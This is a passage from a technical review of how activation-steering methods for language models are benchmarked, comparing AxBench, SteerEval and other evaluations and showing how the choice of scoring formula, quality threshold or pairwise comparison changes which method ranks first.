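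ReFT-r1 ranks below single-direction DiffMean here, the reverse of their order on AxBench. A likely reason is that ReFT-r1 learns a direction meant to be added to the activations, and blending uses it differently. The models and concepts also differ. ReFT-r1's lead of 0.3 on AxBench held up under every objection about the spacing of the ratings, but it doesn't extend to every way of steering.

Concepts also differ in how precise they are. SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, defines each target at three levels. For autonomy as a personality trait, the broad target is to express autonomy, the middle one is to express it through self-directed choices, and the narrow one is to use the word "self-authored". There are eight concepts at each level in each of three domains: personality, sentiment and language features. The judge rates the concept, instruction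 following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the score is their harmonic mean. These are the averages over the three domains for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Broad target | Middle | Narrow target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting, without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The two activation methods, DiffMean and RePS, match prompting on broad targets. On narrow targets, DiffMean does no better than the unsteered model, and RePS is far behind prompting. The pattern is much the same in the Qwen and Llama models. Prompting has an advantage on narrow targets because the prompt can contain the required word. DiffMean averages over whole texts, so one word makes up only a tiny part of the difference.

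The order of the two activation methods also depends on the level. DiffMean and RePS would tie on a benchmark of broad traits, but RePS would be far ahead on one of required words. The paper suggests that this sensitivity helps explain why prompting so often wins on AxBench, whose concepts tend to be narrow. If so, AxBench may understate how well activation steering works for targets such as politeness or enthusiasm.

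#### A repair that was only a label

Steering can also produce the right output for the wrong reason. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model was almost perfect on cases like inferring "Bob is a friend of Alice" from "Alice is a friend of Bob". But it also inferred "Alice is married to Alice" from "Alice is married to Bob", and it recognised none of the 4,957 contradictions.

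Researchers made a steering vector by subtracting the average activations of failed cases from those of successful ones, and added it in a late layer. When they applied it only to question types that contain contradictions, accuracy on those questions rose from 0 to 100%. Results on the other types stayed the same because the vector was switched off for them. On a benchmark, this would look as if the model's ability to reason had been repaired.

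Then they applied the vector to questions the model already answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called valid conclusions contradictions. The vector mostly pushed it towards the word "contradiction". In the training cases, the model nearly always succeeded on a contradiction by giving that label and failed by giving the other one, so subtracting the averages captured the label as well as, or instead of, any reasoning. A vector from principal component analysis similarly reduced accuracy to 44.2%.

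A check on unrelated tasks would have missed this bias. "Contradiction" is never a candidate answer to a trivia question, so favoring it does no harm there. To detect the bias, a test has to use related questions with the same possible answers. SteerScope's exams mostly cover unrelated tasks, so they could miss a similar fault in concept steering.

For AxBench, one could ask a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge which bridge connects Manhattan with Brooklyn. A model that answers "the Golden Gate Bridge" is biased towards a phrase. If it instead names the Brooklyn Bridge and then compares it with the Golden Gate, it has inserted the concept while still telling the two bridges apart. The overall score can't distinguish these answers, because the wrong one is also fluent, on topic and prominently features the concept.

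How the vector produces the phrase should matter a great deal to an interpretability researcher who wants to show that a direction represents the bridge, but it may not matter to a developer who only wants the phrase to appear. This test would be especially useful for the features that Arad and colleagues select for steering, because those features strongly favour a few particular words.

### Inserting concepts and controlling models

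A defender of AxBench can answer that a benchmark for inserting concepts doesn't have to test everything. One that covered every possible side effect would be expensive and hard to interpret, and researchers who study directions inside a model may not care how well the model does maths.

This is a good defence of the narrow claim that the method inserts concepts well, and there is decent evidence that the score tracks insertion. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the random control vector changed the overall score by only −0.006 on the smaller model and 0.027 on the larger, so disturbing the activations doesn't raise the score much by itself. With enough training data, A-PSR seems to insert AxBench's kind of concept into everyday answers better than a prompt does, at least on the two Gemma models. Variety and precision still limit the claim, because most people would consider a method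 worse at inserting concepts if it always picks a dog or can't produce a required word.

"This method controls models well" is a much larger claim, and papers can easily make it without meaning to because "steering" suggests a driver who decides where the car goes. A method that controls a model well also leaves alone what it wasn't meant to change, and keeps working when the prompt changes. The evidence doesn't support ranking A-PSR above prompting for control. A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly but also does more damage, and the overall score counts the stronger expression but leaves out most of the added damage.

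The overall score predicts some of what it omits. Methods that learn their intervention tend to score higher than those that don't, and in SteerScope they also tend to have better trade-offs between concept and side effects. So a very low score is a fair reason to drop a method. But developers are most likely to be choosing among the top methods, such as A-PSR and prompting, where a higher score has not meant less damage.

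The evidence on prompting is also incomplete. Siu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues compare activation methods with each other and with unsteered models, but not with a steering prompt. A prompt to mention the bridge might also make a model more sycophantic, or stop working when a user assigns the model another role. Until someone runs the same tests on prompting, the evidence that it controls models better will come mainly from SteerScope, which used eleven measures and two small models.

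## Whether the ranking changes when the ratings are combined differently

The formula used to combine the three ratings determines how the damage they record counts against the concept, though no formula can account for damage they don't record. The harmonic mean is only one of several defensible formulas. If two methods keep the same order under all of them, nobody has to settle which formula is best. But if the order changes, the claim that one method steers better than the other depends partly on the choice of formula.

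### Which formulas count as alternatives

People who rank countries have the same problem, since indices of development or innovation also combine unlike things. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. It recommends a robustness analysis: change the debatable choices, such as the weights or the formula, and see how far the ranking moves. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola did this in 2005 for the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, varying several choices at once because their effects can interact. A simple summary of the result is the average shift in rank:

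R = (1/M) × Σ |usual rank − alternative rank|

M is the number of countries or, here, the number of steering methods. An R of 0 means the order stays the same, and an R of 1 means the methods move by one place on average.

Comparing rankings under different formulas is informative only if someone could defend those formulas. Any steering ranking will break down if the concept rating gets no weight. It seems reasonable to require that a formula's score never falls when a rating rises, that the formula uses all three ratings, and that it suits some identifiable user. Ideally, the researcher also chooses the formula before seeing which method it favours. Using the concept rating alone fails the second requirement, but it is still useful as an extreme case.

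These are the scores that four formulas give to a single response:

| Ratings, in any order | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest rating | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.59 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1.26 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three formulas suit a developer who has to discard any answer that doesn't mention the bridge, while the arithmetic mean suits one who prefers a mention of it but can still use a good answer without one.

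### Formulas that keep the zero

The harmonic mean, the geometric mean and the lowest rating are all 0 for any response with a zero rating, so they can differ only on the other responses. For those, the geometric mean is at most 5.8% higher than the harmonic mean, and the lowest rating is at most a third lower than the harmonic mean. The same limits hold for averages over any number of responses. So switching from the harmonic mean to the geometric mean can't reverse the order of two methods whose overall scores differ by more than 5.8%, and switching to the lowest rating can't reverse it if one score is more than 1.5 times the other.

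The composite scores are enough to settle much of this question without the individual ratings. In the AxBench table, switching to the geometric mean could change the order of only one pair of neighbours, the two SAE variants at 0.165 and 0.157. ReFT-r1's score is 2.3 times DiffMean's, so it would stay ahead even if the lowest rating were used as the score. Prompting would also stay ahead of ReFT-r1 (0.894 to 0.543) under either method. It would stay ahead of LoReFT under the geometric mean, but not necessarily under the lowest rating. HyperSteer's lead over prompting is about 1.5% and could disappear under either method.

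These limits apply to a fixed set of responses. Retuning the steering strength on the new formula would change the responses, so the limits would no longer hold exactly.

### Counting wins instead of averaging

Wu and colleagues also report win rates. For each concept, they compare a method's overall score with the SAE method's and count a tie as half a win. A win rate ignores the size of each difference, so very high scores on a few concepts can't give a method a high win rate.

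On the average of the four settings, mean scores and win rates put all twelve methods in the same order, from prompting (0.894 and 94.5%) to the supervised steering vector (0.026 and 34.3%). ReFT-r1 wins 81.8% of the time and DiffMean 58.7%. (The paper's text gives 88.0% and 61.6%, but the table's four settings average to the lower figures.)

Close pairs do change places within single settings. These are the top five methods on the smaller model at layer 10:

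| Method | Mean overall score | Win rate against the SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 88.9% |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 90.0% |
| Full finetuning | 0.637 | 90.0% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 85.0% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 85.2% |

LoReFT leads on the mean, while prompting and full finetuning lead on wins. The finetuning figures are weak evidence because Wu and colleagues finetuned the whole model for only 20 concepts. Apart from finetuning, every swap in rank in the four settings is between two methods whose means differ by 0.005 or less, which is too small a difference to justify ranking one above the other.

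The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the win rate is calculated from the overall score. If the harmonic mean gives a response an undeserved 0, that 0 is also used to calculate the win rate.

The win rate also depends on the opponent. On the smaller model at layer 20, the supervised steering vector averages 0.001, so it scored above 0 on at most three of the 500 concepts. Yet its win rate is 32.0%, nearly all of which must come from ties at 0, which count as half a win. The SAE method must therefore have scored 0 on all five test responses for about 64% of the concepts, and a method needs only one passable response to beat it on those.

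The win rate therefore favours methods that succeed occasionally on many concepts. A method with one perfect response out of five on every concept would average only 0.4, but it would win on at least that 64%. A method that was perfect on half the concepts and scored zero on the rest would average 1.0 and have a win rate of about 66%, assuming the SAE method's failures were spread evenly across both halves. A developer supporting many concepts might well prefer the first method. That developer would learn more from head-to-head win rates between the leading methods than from win rates against a weak method.

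### Adding the ratings up

The arithmetic mean is a much harder test for the ranking. Yang and colleagues publish, for each method, the average gain in concept rating and the average losses in relevance and fluency, all relative to the unsteered model. Subtracting the two losses from the gain gives three times the change in the arithmetic mean. They don't report this sum, but it follows directly from their figures. These are the results for English prompts on Gemma-2-2B, for the 13 methods that raised the overall score by at least 0.1:

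| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Gain minus losses | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.832 | 0.844 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 | 0.749 | 0.877 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.746 | 0.798 |
| Fixed-sentence prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.442 | 0.601 |
| Full finetuning | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.096 | 0.392 | 0.725 |
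| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.343 | 0.156 | 0.294 | 0.584 |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 | 0.271 | 0.633 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 | 0.244 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 | 0.158 | 0.449 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.706 | 0.541 | 0.348 | −0.183 | 0.359 |
| S-PSR | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.377 | −0.185 | 0.321 |
| DiffMean | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | −0.211 | 0.219 |

(The fixed-sentence prompt uses the same wording for every concept, whereas ordinary prompting has a language model write a text for each one. S-PSR is the version of A-PSR that acts at a single layer.)

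A-PSR ranks first and prompting third by overall score, but prompting ranks first and A-PSR second by arithmetic mean. Prompting ranks only sixth by concept gain alone. The bottom four methods in the table keep their ranks under the arithmetic mean, but the last three go from a gain over the unsteered model to a loss. Of all 23 methods, 13 score below the unsteered model on the arithmetic mean, and 12 of those 13 score above it on the overall score.

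#### Why the sign changes

An unsteered answer to the $10 question typically gets ratings of 0, 2 and 2. The arithmetic mean of these ratings is 1.33 and the harmonic mean is 0, so a steering method can score lower than this answer only under the arithmetic mean.

An invented example gives results close to DiffMean's row in the table. Suppose 100 answers are each rated 0 for concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency. Steering adds the bridge to 15 of them, which then get 2 on all three ratings. It turns another 13 into unrelated gibberish, rated 0 on all three, and leaves 72 unchanged. The average concept rating rises by 0.30, while relevance and fluency each fall by 0.26. The average harmonic mean rises from 0 to 0.30, but the average arithmetic mean falls from 1.33 to 1.26.

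The two formulas treat the 13 ruined answers differently. Under the arithmetic mean, a ruined answer lowers the score by 1.33 and a success raises it by 0.67, so one failure cancels two successes. Under the harmonic mean, a ruined answer doesn't lower the score, because an answer without the bridge scores zero with or without the damage. A developer who discards every answer without the bridge loses nothing from these failures, but one who sends all 100 answers to users has spoiled 13 good ones to get 15 bridges, and may reasonably think that a bad trade. Whether DiffMean is better than no steering therefore depends on what happens to the answers that don't contain the concept, which a benchmark's designers can't know in advance.

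#### How far to trust the new order

The first four methods in the table are best treated as tied. Prompting leads A-PSR by 0.072 on the sum, which is only 0.024 on the mean. The scores come from 50 concepts (13 for full finetuning). If the gap between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.5 across concepts, its standard error would be about 0.07.

The comparison is also unfair to the adjustable methods. Yang and colleagues chose each steering strength to maximise the overall score, and maximising the arithmetic mean instead would generally lead to weaker steering. As the strength approaches zero, a method's results approach those of the unsteered model, so no adjustable method would have to score far below that model. A-PSR might even regain first place. Prompting has no strength to adjust, so its score would not change.

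This points to a weakness of the arithmetic mean as a benchmark score. A search that maximised it could lower a weak method's steering strength until the method did almost nothing, and a group of methods would then tie with the unsteered model. Under the harmonic mean, a method can score higher by steering the model than by leaving it almost unchanged.

The same change at the top occurs with other prompts. Averaged over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, A-PSR again has the larger gain in overall score (0.867 against 0.846), while prompting has the larger sum (0.815 against 0.707). The responses are new, but the concepts, judge and strengths are the same, so this isn't fully independent evidence.

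On Gemma-2-9B, the formula matters much less at the top. A-PSR leads prompting on the overall score and also on the sum, by 1.108 to 1.004. Its combined loss of relevance and fluency there is 0.30, compared with 0.55 on the smaller model, so there is less damage for the arithmetic mean to count. The average shifts in rank for the same 13 methods show the difference:

| Change of formula | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
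|---|---|---|
| Harmonic to arithmetic mean | 1.1 places | 0.2 places |
| Harmonic mean to concept alone | 1.2 places | 2.2 places |

On the larger model, the only methods that swap places under the arithmetic mean are LoReFT and HyperSteer, which were 0.004 apart. Ignoring relevance and fluency changes the ranking far more. Prompting drops from second to ninth, and ReFT-r1 rises from eleventh to fifth because it expresses the concept strongly but loses 0.91 points of relevance.

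#### A second set of ratings

Heyman and Vandeputte publish the average of each rating for prompting and eight activation methods, this time over all 500 concepts. Four of the eight act at a single layer. The other four act at every layer, and they differ in whether the strength is constant or varies by token and in what the training tries to reproduce: the activations under a steering prompt, or the text of the example responses. These are the results for prompting and those four on the smaller model:

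| Method | Overall score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the averages | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR, trained on activations | 0.871 | 1.178 | 1.165 | 1.042 |
| Constant strength, trained on text | 0.792 | 1.162 | 1.147 | 1.010 |
| Constant strength, trained on activations | 0.783 | 1.106 | 1.100 | 1.016 |
| Prompting | 0.720 | 1.184 | 1.107 | 0.719 |
| A-PSR, trained on text | 0.690 | 1.175 | 1.115 | 0.779 |

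Only the overall score comes directly from the paper. The arithmetic mean column is exact, because averaging the ratings before or after combining them gives the same result. The last two columns average the ratings before combining them, so they show how balanced a method is overall, not how good its typical response is.

In this comparison, which has ten times as many concepts, prompting ranks fourth of nine on the overall score, first on the arithmetic mean, fourth on the geometric mean and sixth on the lowest average. The arithmetic mean moves prompting to the top here too, but its lead over A-PSR is again tiny, at 0.006. On the larger model, A-PSR leads prompting by 1.120 to 1.054 on the overall score, and the two are nearly level on the arithmetic mean (1.347 and 1.348).

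Heyman and Vandeputte attribute A-PSR's advantage over prompting to the concept rating, and note that on the smaller model it comes with a noticeable drop in relevance. So the more heavily a formula penalises low relevance, the more it favours prompting over A-PSR.

Fluency hardly affects this ranking. Across the nine methods on the smaller model, average fluency ranges only from 0.94 to 1.07, while the concept rating ranges from 0.35 to 1.06 and relevance from 1.28 to 1.78. Because fluency is almost the same for every method, it can't do much to separate them, whatever weight the formula gives it. Even with equal weights, differences in the three-part score therefore come mostly from concept and relevance.

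### How much the concept should count

Using an arithmetic mean requires choosing weights, and equal weights are also a choice. On Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR passes prompting once the concept rating counts about 1.2 times as much as each of the other two. In the table above, A-PSR scores 0.355 higher than prompting on the concept and 0.427 lower on relevance and fluency combined, so the two methods tie at a ratio of 0.427/0.355, or 1.20. LoReFT passes prompting at a ratio of about 1.3, and LoRA at 1.7.

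A ratio of 1.2 would give the concept 38% of the total weight instead of 33%. Few people could say with confidence which weight fits their needs. So if the losses count at all, the formula can't determine which of the two methods is better on the smaller model.

On the larger model, the result is less sensitive to the weights. When relevance and fluency have equal weights, A-PSR ranks first if the concept has between about 25% and 68% of the total weight. Prompting ranks first below that range, and the fixed-sentence prompt ranks first above it because it has the highest concept gain.

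One can also ask how often each method wins over all possible weightings, giving every set of three weights that add up to 1 the same chance. The published averages allow an exact answer:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting first | 57% | 37% |
| A-PSR first | 41% | 29% |
| LoReFT first | 2% | 0% |
| Fixed-sentence prompt first | 0% | 34% |

These shares are easy to overinterpret because they include weightings that nobody would defend, such as 5% for the concept. Under about 12% of the weightings, the smaller model would score higher unsteered than with any method in the table. The fixed-sentence prompt does well on the larger model mainly when relevance has little weight, since it slightly improves fluency but lowers relevance by half a point. The shares still show that only a few methods can win and that none wins under every weighting.

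The 13 methods tested on Gemma-2-2B form 78 pairs. In 28 of them, one method does at least as well as the other on all three averages, so no weighted sum can reverse their order, and the harmonic mean ranks them the same way. Prompting is the better method in seven of these pairs, including those with RePS, HyperSteer and ReFT-r1. In the other 50 pairs, each method leads on at least one average, though often one method's lead is much larger than the other's.

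ReFT-r1 has a clear lead over DiffMean on the smaller model. It gains 0.369 more on the concept and loses 0.054 less fluency, but it loses 0.054 more relevance. For DiffMean to come out ahead, relevance would have to count nearly eight times as much as each of the other ratings. ReFT-r1's lead is less secure on the larger model. It gains 0.784 more on the concept but loses 0.611 more on fluency and relevance combined, so DiffMean passes it if the concept counts less than about 0.78 times as much as each of the other two. Someone who cared mostly about answer quality could then prefer DiffMean to ReFT-r1, but at these settings and that weighting, no steering beats both methods.

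#### A million weightings of the side effects

Yang and colleagues also tested different weights, but only for the eleven side effects, and kept the concept rating separate. They drew a million sets of weights from each of three distributions. For each set, they checked whether any other method, at any strength, had both a higher concept rating and a lower composite side effect than prompting. If none did, they counted prompting as undominated.

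| How the weights vary | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Any combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Most of the weight on a few measures | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The figures are the shares of draws in which prompting was undominated. They are evidence against the objection that prompting looks good only because all eleven side effects count equally. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects is more likely to find a method that beats prompting on both counts, but even then prompting usually stays undominated.

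Being undominated doesn't make prompting the best method, because the test doesn't specify how much weight the concept should get. Even the unsteered model would pass under any weighting that gives every steering method a lower overall score than the unsteered model.

#### When the total hides a lead

The benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* allows a narrower comparison, because it publishes the concept score and the harmonic mean but not the other two ratings. Averaged over its three domains, these are the scores from 0 to 4 for Gemma-2-9B:

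| Target | Score | Prompting | DiffMean | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Concept alone | 2.66 | 3.02 | 3.10 |
| Broad | Harmonic mean | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Middle | Concept alone | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| Middle | Harmonic mean | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Narrow | Concept alone | 2.76 | 0.09 | 2.02 |
| Narrow | Harmonic mean | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

On broad targets, both activation methods lead prompting by about 0.4 on the concept rating, but they tie with it on the harmonic mean. On middle targets, the methods nearly tie on the concept rating, but prompting clearly leads on the harmonic mean. On narrow targets, prompting is far ahead on both measures. Switching from the concept rating alone to the harmonic mean always helps prompting in this table, presumably because prompting damages the rest of the answer less.

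With the Qwen model, RePS beats prompting with three examples on broad targets by 2.91 to 2.75 on the concept rating, but loses by 2.79 to 3.08 on the harmonic mean. An interpretability researcher who wants to know whether a direction can produce a trait would care more about the concept rating, and a developer would care more about the harmonic mean, so reporting a single total leaves out the comparison that one of them would care more about.

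### Why other leaderboards move less

On some other leaderboards, using a different type of mean barely changes the rankings. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) score how well 26 models handle long inputs by taking the harmonic mean of three category scores. The categories are basic operations such as retrieval, applied tasks such as understanding code, and two broader tests whose input length can't be varied. They report that the rankings change little under other aggregation rules. Park and Kim likewise found that a different mean barely changed the order of their small vision-language models.

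In ATLAS, the benchmark's coverage affected the ranking more than the method of combining results did. When Huang and colleagues extended the tests from inputs of 128,000 tokens to inputs of a million, 20 of the 26 models changed position and seven moved by at least two places. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth.

Steering differs from both cases in how the parts of the score relate to each other. A model that is good at basic operations on long inputs tends to be good at applied tasks too. In ATLAS the two share 61% of their variance across models at the shorter lengths, a correlation of about 0.78. When the parts rank models similarly, any sensible formula will produce a similar ranking. In steering, methods that rate higher on one part tend to rate lower on another. Among the 13 methods on Gemma-2-2B, those with a larger gain on the concept tend to lose more relevance, with a correlation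 of about 0.35. The ranking of methods with different strengths then depends on the formula.

The benchmarks also differ in how often zeros occur. AxBench combines the ratings of single responses, where zeros are common because a plain answer to an everyday question usually doesn't mention the concept. ATLAS and Park and Kim's benchmark combine averages over many tests, which are rarely 0. For category scores of 60, 70 and 80, the arithmetic mean is 70 and the harmonic mean is 69. An average close to 0 can still matter, as it did for Gemma-3-4B in Park and Kim's results.

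## Reporting steering without a single total

Combining scores into a single total requires deciding how much relevance and fluency a user would give up for more of the concept. Researchers can leave that decision to the reader by reporting concept scores separately from losses in relevance and fluency. Several steering papers from 2026 do this in different ways, each with its own assumptions.

### The concept at a fixed quality

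Heyman and Vandeputte compare methods at equal quality on a benchmark of three personality traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. For each trait, the steered model answers each of 20 questions ten times. Judges rate every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. They report the trait rating each method reaches when its average coherence is 80.

For each method, a binary search looks for the strength that gives an average coherence of 80. It starts with the range from 0 to 10 and tries the midpoint. If the average coherence there is above 80, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Narrowing the range to 0.01 takes ten rounds. Since any strength tried is unlikely to give exactly 80, the search then interpolates the trait rating between the nearest results on either side. If one strength gives a coherence of 84 and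 a trait rating of 60, and a slightly higher one gives 76 and 70, the trait rating at a coherence of 80 is 65.

This needs no weights, and because the search looks only at coherence, it doesn't favour strengths whose trait ratings were high by luck. But somebody has to choose the level, and the order of methods can depend on it. Heyman and Vandeputte also report results at the coherence that prompting reaches. These are some of their figures for a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights, for vectors added at one layer with the same strength at every token of the response:

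| Method | Trait at coherence 80 | Trait at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Vector trained on activations | 73.5 | 50.5 |
| Vector trained on text | 70.9 | 52.3 |
| Prompting | none | 71.6 |

The ranking of the three vectors reverses between the two coherence levels. DiffMean is slightly ahead when somewhat confused text is allowed, but far behind when the text must be as coherent as prompted text. A lenient coherence level can also hide differences between strong methods. The four methods that act at every layer of this model score between 95.3 and 96.8 at a coherence of 80, but between 65.7 and 83.9 at prompting's coherence.

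Prompting has no result at 80 because a prompt has no adjustable strength. Heyman and Vandeputte still describe the better of their single-layer methods as ahead of prompting at that level on this model, by 83.3 to 71.6. That comparison allows their method to lose more coherence than prompting does. At equal coherence, their method scores 60.9 and prompting is ahead.

A single steering strength usually can't bring two ratings to chosen levels at once, so this approach works best with one measure of quality. On AxBench, a method could hold fluency at 1.5 while its answers drifted off topic. The measure of quality also has to be independent of the trait. Here the instructions for the coherence judge limit the top rating to answers without hallucinations, although hallucination is one of the three traits. They also allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100, so it isn't clear how often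 a vector loses coherence points for successfully inducing hallucination.

### A minimum quality

A minimum is less demanding than an exact match, and it can cover several ratings. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses one for emotions and personality traits: among the strengths at which average fluency and adherence to the task both reach 85 out of 100, it takes the one with the highest trait rating. The paper also applies a minimum to AxBench's fluency and relevance ratings, for 50 concepts and three models. There it still reports the overall score, as a percentage gain over the unsteered model:

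| Minimum for both ratings | Concepts left | CCS | Linear-AcT | PCA | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 404% | 198% | 193% | 143% |
| 1.0 | 50 | 368% | 182% | 180% | 129% |
| 1.2 | 50 | 303% | 162% | 138% | 101% |
| 1.4 | 45 | 193% | 128% | 96% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 184% | 138% | 119% | 67% |
| 1.6 | 11 | 91% | 74% | 87% | 48% |
| 1.7 | 0 | none | none | none | none |

(CCS, the paper's own method, removes from a difference of averages the directions along which other concepts vary more. Linear-AcT learns a map that moves ordinary activations to where the concept's activations lie.)

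With a minimum of 1.0, no method loses more than a tenth of its gain. Concepts start to drop out above 1.2, and none are left at 1.7, because the comparison keeps only concepts for which every method has a steering strength that meets the minimum on every model.

When the minimum rises from 1.4 to 1.5, the average results for PCA and Linear-AcT rise because 13 concepts on which they did badly drop out. The stricter minimum can't have improved their steering on any one concept, since it only removes strengths. For example, a method that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on three concepts averages 0.6. If a stricter minimum lowers the first two scores to 0.8 and 0.6 and removes the third concept, the average rises to 0.7 even though no score improved.

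CCS stays first throughout. The paper describes the order of the other methods as unchanged too, but PCA passes Linear-AcT at 1.6, although that comparison covers only 11 concepts.

The comparison gets worse if each method's average includes only the concepts for which at least one of its steering strengths meets the minimum. On personality traits, raising the minimum from 85 to 90 puts Linear-AcT ahead of CCS, 25% to 17%. On the Gemma model, however, Linear-AcT's average omits a trait for which none of its strengths passed. It would be fairer to keep every concept and give a method the unsteered score wherever none of its strengths passes, since a developer would presumably leave the model unsteered then.

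How strict a minimum is also depends on the judge. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* had 23 people rate 296 AxBench responses with nearly the same instructions as its judge. They gave 77% of the responses a 2 for fluency, while the judge gave 59% of them a 1. A fluency minimum of 1.5 would therefore exclude far fewer responses if people did the rating. The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and people's was also only 0.19 for fluency, compared with 0.55 for the concept, though the fluency correlation is low partly because people's ratings hardly varied.

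Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, avoid some of this problem by setting the minimum coherence relative to a baseline. They steer models towards honesty or compassion when the system prompt demands the opposite, and look for the strongest expression of the trait that keeps coherence at 90% or more of the unsteered model's score with a benign prompt. If a judge lowers every coherence rating by the same proportion, the result doesn't change.

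Absolute and relative minimums usually apply to averages, so a method can meet a fluency minimum of 1.5 even if a quarter of its responses are unreadable.

### Curves and the methods they leave unranked

Researchers can show all levels of quality instead of choosing one. Castillo and colleagues test each adjustable method at 12 strengths and plot the concept rating against the harmonic mean of the other two ratings, which gives a curve for each method. Method A dominates method B if, for every point on B's curve, A has a point that is at least as good on both axes and sometimes better. When A dominates B, no weighting of the two axes can favour B.

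In their plots, DiffMean comes close to the concept rating of a model they built for steering, but only at strengths where the quality of DiffMean's text has collapsed. A single point per method could have shown either DiffMean's high concept rating or its good text, depending on the strength.

Curves often cross. Here is an invented example:

| Quality required | Best concept rating, method A | Best concept rating, method B |
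|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Neither method dominates. B is better for someone who needs nearly undamaged answers, and A is better for everyone who can accept more damage, so leaving them unranked is correct. CCS and Linear-AcT are a real example. CCS leads at every minimum in the table above, but on all three models Linear-AcT's curve rises above CCS's over a short range of high fluency, where its concept ratings are well below CCS's best. These curves measure quality by fluency alone, so they don't penalize off-topic answers.

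A curve can also hide the benefit of tuning the strength for each concept. On emotions, PCA's curve lies well below DiffMean's, yet PCA has the higher result in the paper's table at most quality levels. Each point on the curve uses one strength for all seven emotions, while the table uses a strength selected for each. PCA's best strength varies more between emotions, so it gains more from separate tuning. A plot's caption should therefore state whether all concepts share a strength.

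Castillo and colleagues' quality axis also combines ratings into a total, so a fluent, loosely relevant answer and a clumsy, fully relevant one both get 1.33. Separate plots of relevance and fluency would distinguish them, although one method might beat another in both plots but at different strengths. The safest comparison checks all three ratings at a single strength for each method.

### Comparing responses in pairs

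A judge who can't say whether a response deserves 60 or 70 may still be able to say which of two responses is better. Herbster and colleagues use this to check their choice of steering strength. For each method and trait, five strengths and two unsteered baselines enter a tournament, in which the judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The results become Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

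P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the Elo ratings of A and B. A lead of 100 points predicts a win 64% of the time. Like Rasch models, Elo doesn't assume that a judge's levels are evenly spaced, but it does assume that contestants can be ranked on a single scale. That assumption fails if A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

The tournament ranked the strengths in the same order as the absolute scores did, so the order was not a product of the 100-point scale. But the same model judged both times, and any preference it has for a certain kind of text could affect both results. Asking for the better response also leaves the judge to weigh the trait against coherence, which brings back a total with unstated weights.

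Asking about one quality at a time avoids this. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steer answers to climate questions towards one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or the ethics of the future. A judge decides which of two answers to the same question, one steered and one unsteered, emphasises a named value more. The researchers chose pairs because absolute scores could hardly detect such small shifts, with an R² (the share of variation explained) below 0.03.

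They summarise the result as the net steering effect:

net steering effect = target effect − spillover

The target effect is the steered answer's win rate on the intended value, and spillover is its average win rate on the other three values, with ties counted as half a win. Measuring spillover is similar to checking whether text steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge also scores well for chess. If steering towards social justice makes an answer more opinionated about everything, both figures rise and the net effect (target effect minus spillover) stays near zero.

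Pan and colleagues found that the directions for different values overlap, and they derived a correction that removes the overlap. The results below are for a small Llama model, with directions found by subtracting averages:

| Steering | Target effect | Spillover | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction, four values | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| With the correction, four values | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
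| With the correction, future ethics only | 48.8% | 46.0% | 2.7% |

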